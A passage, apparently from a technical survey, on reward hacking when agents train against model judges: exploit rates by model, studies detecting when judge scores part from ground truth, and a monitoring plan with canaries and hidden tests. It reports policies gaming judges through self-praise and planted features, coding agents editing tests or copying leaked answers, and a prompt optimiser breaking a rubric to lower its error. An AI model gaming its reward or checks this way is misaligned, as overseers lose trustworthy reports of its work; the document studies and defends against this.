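| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. One scenario out of 25 is 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated attempts or partial scores. The figures describe behaviour in Gray Swan's scenarios, and a model's rate under a particular developer's judge could be much higher or lower. They also don't show what a model would learn from further training on a flawed score.

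Even the low rates matter when a developer samples several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. If each attempt independently has a 4.1% chance of exploiting a flaw, 16 attempts have a 49% chance of including at least one exploit. At 0.8%, the chance is 12% for 16 attempts and 55% for 100. If the judge gives exploits the highest score, the developer will select one whenever it appears.

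## Detecting that score and goal have parted, and limiting the damage

The judge's score rises both when the agent improves and when it starts to exploit the judge, so the developer has to compare the score with a second measurement to tell which is happening.

### What a training log can show

The easiest second measurement to obtain is a score from another judge that is not used in training. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained small chat models, about the size of GPT-2, and compared the reward model's scores with ratings from two such judges, primarily a Claude model and secondarily GPT-4o-mini. The chat models answered the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the policy). For each prompt, Abahana noted whether the reward and the ratings had gone up or down since the previous checkpoint.

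The first three columns below follow Abahana's classification, and the last gives a sensible next check.

| Reward | Main outside judge | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Real improvement | A sample against ground truth, in case the policy has fooled both |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | The answers whose reward rose most |
| Down | Down | Training is damaging the policy | Learning rate, output format, repetition |
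| Down | Up | The reward model penalises something good | The answers on which the two differ most |
| Flat | Flat | The policy has hardly changed | Whether a limit on drift is too strict |
| Any | The two outside judges move in opposite directions | At least one judge is unreliable here | Human ratings of those answers |

One prompt was a request for advice on tax software. The earlier checkpoint named H&R Block and TurboTax, while the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, and the outside ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

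Averages can hide such cases. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of the most aggressive run, the reward rose and the main judge's rating fell on 12 of the 64 prompts, even though the average reward fell and the average rating rose. A developer should therefore compare checkpoints task by task.

A single comparison is weak evidence, though. Abahana classified 37 of the 256 comparisons in the aggressive setting (14.5%) as reward hacking because the reward rose while the main rating fell. The reverse happened in 30 comparisons, both scores rose in 26, and both fell in 27. If the two scores had moved at random in these 120 comparisons, each pattern would have occurred about 30 times, so chance could explain most of the apparent hacking. A developer can measure this noise by sampling two answers to each prompt from the same checkpoint and counting how often the second has a higher reward but a lower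 rating than the first.

Disagreement between the outside judges needs similar care. Their average ratings moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint comparisons, but most of these movements were tiny. When Abahana ignored changes of 0.1 or less, only one disagreement remained.

Abahana also trained a simple model to predict which prompts would show reward hacking at the next checkpoint. It flagged 79% of the reward hacking cases, but five out of six flags were wrong. Its strongest predictor was a high previous rating from the main judge. An answer with an unusually high rating tends to get a lower one next time by chance, so the model may have partly predicted noise.

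### Planting a bias to learn when hacking starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows when the policy began to exploit the judge, so there is no right answer against which to test a detector. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide one with a test environment called CHERRL. They plant a known bias in the reward:

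reward = clean score + 0.5 × b.

A standard judge gives the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature (certain words, a friendly closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a particular layout) and to 0 otherwise. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total, while the researchers record both parts. The standard judge has its own biases, so the clean score is only a reference.

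Wang and colleagues trained the policy on following instructions and on health questions, with one planted bias per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias. They date the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the reward exceeds the clean score by a set amount and a set share of the top-scoring answers contain the feature the bias favors. They try 12 combinations of thresholds, take the most common result as the onset, and report the full range.

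The policy began exploiting a feature anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It did so soonest when good answers already contained the feature about as often as bad ones did. It didn't exploit self-praise, which was rarer in good answers, until step 460 or later in both settings. A run that looks clean for its first 400 steps can therefore still go wrong.

An outside judge could have missed the damage. The policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a planted bias. But it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, which a model judges, with 10.5 against 8.5.

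Wang and colleagues then built an agent that finds the onset from the training log. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the two parts of the reward. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, and measures how common that shortcut is at several training steps. It then narrows the search to the steps where the shortcut spreads and reads high-scoring answers from them. It raises an alert only if a proposed shortcut passes these checks.

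The table compares its best version with a fixed monitor, which reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and does not compare the steps.

| Task and planted bias | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
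| Health, closing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | None |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | None |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | None |

The agent's errors total 120 steps. The layout run accounts for 82 of them, but the policy changed gradually in that run and the estimate still fell within the range. The monitor missed three runs, probably because a friendly closing phrase looks harmless until someone notices that nearly every answer now ends with one.

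The agent's dates are good, but they are not yet an early warning, because it had the log of the whole run, including the steps where the shortcut was obvious. Wang and colleagues also scored it only on the six runs in which hacking occurred, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. The planted biases leave visible words or layouts, which are easier to find than a false claim about a tool's output. Even so, the agent sometimes misidentified the shortcut. In the run with friendly closing phrases, it named padding with commentary instead. Its date can help a developer choose a checkpoint to return to, but a person should read the answers to find the cause.

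### Why models catch some hacks and miss others

The detection agent looks for a trend across many answers. Two studies instead asked a model to recognise reward hacking in a single piece of work, and got nearly opposite results.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. A judge then read the problem and the final program, and decided whether the program was an honest attempt. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 as judge missed no known hacks and raised one false alarm. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some valid answers or break the stated rules, it missed two known hacks and raised two false alarms. Gabor and colleagues conclude that such judges are highly effective in unambiguous cases.

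The low false-alarm rate is well supported, since the test covered 308 programs. The claim about misses is much less well supported, because Gabor and colleagues count only 12 hacks. Judging by the rates they give for each agent, about four of these were on unambiguous problems. A judge that catches half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. People mainly reviewed programs that an automatic method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would probably have been counted as honest.

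*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could detect reward hacking from the task, the transcript of the run and the official result. Its accuracy averaged 36.4% over three trials. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, which is worse than chance. The paper gives the sample as 40 runs, though the error rates would fit 40 of each kind better.

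Much of the difference probably comes from the evidence the models were given. When a program in EvilGenie contains memorised answers to the tests, those answers are in the file the judge reads. A BenchShield transcript often lacks the decisive fact, such as whether a file was off limits or whether an edited file ever reached the scoring program. In one task, an honest run and a run that copied leaked answers both submitted valid results and received the same reward. The labels also count attempts at cheating that never affected the score, and a model shown the official result could easily dismiss those attempts.

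The tasks differ too. EvilGenie's judge reads one program, while BenchShield's runs are long and begin with legitimate work. Half of the first attempts at an exploit came more than 60% of the way through the run. A judge that checks only the beginning and the final answer would miss many of them.

The full BenchShield system also records events outside the agent's control, including what went into the scoring and where the reward came from. In a test on 144 runs, it gave a verdict on 126 and was right on about 96% of those, or 84% of all runs if abstentions count as failures. It certified none of the 60 deliberate exploits as clean. The jump from 36% to 96% overstates the value of the extra evidence, because the two tests used different sets of runs and 34 of the 144 were reference solutions that should be easy to clear. The result is still a good reason to give a step judge a record of file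 changes and network requests, and a list of what the task forbids.

### Letting mechanical checks overrule the judge

A developer can also limit what the judge can decide. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the version that scores best. This search puts the same pressure on the score as training would, even though no model's weights change.

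An early prototype was set up to improve a judge's prompt. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the system compared its ratings with reference scores. The optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. After that, the scoring program couldn't read the judge's output and silently recorded a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt.

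Wahi later spent six rounds trying to bring such a judge closer to the reference scores of 54 code directories.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning and verification steps | 44.4% | 0.65 |
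| 5 | Score caps for a similar leak in frontend code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the instructions achieved almost nothing. The sixth and last round changed only the order of the output, not the rubric. Wahi's explanation is that a judge that has already written a score goes on to justify it. Exact agreement in directories went from 25 in the first round to 23 in the fifth and 28 in the sixth. Re-running an unchanged test usually moved Wahi's results by at most one case, so the gain may well be real, but it is small and comes from a single run.

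The reference scores are also weak because most of them came from a model. Senior engineers scored 15 directories, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. The judge's final prompt matched the human scores on 80% of a 15-directory subset used for tuning. If those were the 15 directories the engineers scored, the prompt matched only about 41% of the model's scores on the other 39. The judge may have overfitted to the subset, or the model's scores may be poor.

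Wahi's main remedy is an acceptance path that every proposed change to a prompt must pass:

1. Mechanical checks limit the number of edits and examples, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces the required output format.
2. A language model reviews the change, for instance to see whether a new rule would apply beyond the training cases.
3. The system applies the change and re-runs the training cases. If the pass rate falls, it restores the old prompt.

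The reviewing model can reject a change that passes the mechanical checks but can't approve one that fails them. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, the checks and re-runs stopped 13 changes or results. Six of these were changes that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading the changes more closely might not have revealed these drops.

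The system also hides some test cases from every model that proposes or reviews changes, and includes canaries, which are cases that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from an accident in which agents with access to old result files scored 100% (47 out of 47) on a contract test, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files. One of the reference answers was absurd, so the agents could only have matched it by copying.

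A change can pass these checks without being good. In one of Wahi's systems, the optimiser filled its explanations with terms the judge rewarded, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without any improvement in finding defects. Such a change can be short and keep the right format, and it can pass the re-run because a model judges the reasoning there too. The checks also miss wrong reference labels. After a data error marked a contract as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses, the optimiser removed the correct tax rules from the prompt, which raised the measured pass rate.

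### Remedies, their evidence and their limits

Fresh ground-truth samples show whether the judge still works on the agent's current behaviour. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained models to write summaries that a GPT-4 judge would prefer, and collected human ratings at ten checkpoints. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Their detector flagged the problem at the fourth checkpoint, after a drop of 0.15. Across all their experiments, the flags came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

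But a falling correlation doesn't prove that the judge is getting worse. If training makes the answers more alike in quality, errors of the same size will lower the correlation. With normally distributed quality and errors, halving the spread in quality would by itself lower a correlation of 0.84 to 0.61. The developer should therefore also track the average gap between judge and ground truth, which the labelled-sample correction described earlier already measures. The main limit is the cost of labelling individual steps.

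Mixing in verified outcomes penalizes an exploit whenever it fails a real check. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, adding ground truth on 10% of the problems gave the best accuracy, but a later study found that it did not reliably delay hacking. The reason may be that too few problems were checked. Suppose an exploit gains 0.3 points on tasks that only the judge scores and loses 1 point on tasks with a hidden test. If 10% of tasks have a test, the exploit still gains 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 points on average. The average gain falls to zero only when about 23% of tasks have a test, and even then only if the agent can't tell which tasks those are. Hidden tests can also miss incorrect programs. In EvilGenie, Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test on three problems with programs that didn't solve them in general.

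Limits on drift penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, where the judge's errors are better known. In Abahana's runs, 14.5% of comparisons were classified as reward hacking without a penalty, 7.4% with a weight of 0.001, and 0.8% with weights of 0.005 and 0.01. The share rose to 9.4% with the strongest penalty, 0.03, so a stricter limit isn't reliably safer, although differences between single runs may explain the rise. At 0.005, reward and rating both stayed flat in 99 of 128 comparisons and both improved in only one, so the penalty seems to have prevented hacking mostly by preventing change. Earlier results also show that a penalty may not improve the true score reached at a given distance from the starting point, and that it can fail completely if the judge's errors have a heavy tail.

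Early stopping uses a version of the policy saved before the true score starts to fall. The evidence for it is indirect. The over-optimisation curves have a peak, and the best results with the minimum-based combination of step scores came from checkpoints saved before training ended. Early stopping works only if the developer has ground truth to locate the peak. It also gives up anything else the agent would have learned, even if the judge is wrong about only one type of step. Choosing a checkpoint for its high score inflates that score, so the final score should be measured on new tasks.

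Using several different judges can help because a trick that fools one may not fool another. If the developer rewards the lower of two judges' scores, a step is overrated only when both judges overrate it. If each judge overrates 5% of steps and their errors are independent, that happens on only 0.25% of steps. Real judges' errors overlap, though, and the previous section described a policy that fooled the judge it trained on, a larger reference judge and GPT-4.1. The judges should therefore come from different developers and ideally see different evidence, such as the transcript for one and the file changes for the other.

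Disagreement between judges detects exploitation fairly well. When Akter and colleagues compared several detection methods, disagreement among reward models had an F1 score of 0.687, close to the 0.694 for tracking the correlation with human ratings. Their full method, which also tests whether a score depends on formatting, scored 0.734. A related remedy lowers the reward whenever repeated scores from the same judge vary. In Abahana's aggressive setting, it reduced the share of apparent hacking from 14.5% to about 11%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

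Retraining the judge on the policy's new outputs corrects the errors that the policy has found. People label a sample of recent steps, including the highest-scoring ones, and the developer adds them to the judge's training data or uses them to revise its rubric. The argument for retraining is stronger than the direct evidence that it works. Akter and colleagues report that a judge hardened against gaming reduced the share of gamed outputs from 19.2% to 12.4%, which leaves most of the problem. Wahi's failed rubric changes suggest that fixing known mistakes may not improve the judge overall. Training will also start to push the policy toward errors in the new judge, and CHERRL's late onsets show that it can take hundreds of steps for the policy to exploit them. The developer therefore needs to keep sampling steps after retraining. The new judge's scores aren't comparable with the old judge's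 until both have scored the same set of runs.

### A monitoring plan

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent for 1,000 updates on a judge's step scores and saves a checkpoint every 50 updates. The log should contain:

- the judge's version, its score for every step, and the share of steps without a usable score;
- the length of each run and how often the agent edits, searches, runs tests and reports success;
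- the policy's divergence from its starting point;
- file changes, network requests and the exact files that the tests ran on, stored where the agent can't reach them.

At each of the 20 checkpoints, the agent attempts the same 200 held-out tasks, and hidden tests check the results. Without seeing the judge's scores, people also label 60 steps from each checkpoint's runs, 30 drawn at random and 30 from those with the highest scores. The random steps show the judge's average error, and the top-scoring steps show what training currently rewards most. This takes 4,000 runs and 1,200 labels in total. The developer also adds one canary task.

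If the agent passes the canary, a task it should be unable to pass without cheating, even once, the developer should stop the training run and look for leaked answers or altered tests.

The developer also pauses the run if the hidden tests show a clear decline. Suppose that by update 600 the judge's average score has risen from 0.70 to 0.78, but the number of tasks passed has fallen from 116 at the best earlier checkpoint to 98. The agent now fails 30 tasks that it used to pass and passes 12 that it used to fail. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred comparisons. But luck may have raised the best earlier checkpoint's score, so the developer tests both checkpoints on 200 new tasks and stops the run if the newer one is clearly worse again.

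The remaining trigger is the quality of the top-scoring steps. If about 10% of them were bad at the start, the developer pauses when people find eight or more bad steps among the 30. If the rate hasn't changed, this happens in less than 1% of checks, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 checks is about 14%. The developer therefore labels another 30 top-scoring steps and stops if at least eight of those are bad too. If the true rate has risen to 40%, each check has a 96% chance of finding at least eight bad steps.

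Even if no alarm has gone off, further training on this judge is probably not worth the risk if its score rises for three checkpoints in a row with no gain on the hidden tests.

After training stops, the developer reads the bad steps that the judge scored highest, identifies what feature they share, and counts how often it occurs at earlier checkpoints. Once the judge scores those steps correctly and is still as accurate as before on the older labelled steps, training can resume from the last checkpoint before the feature began to spread.
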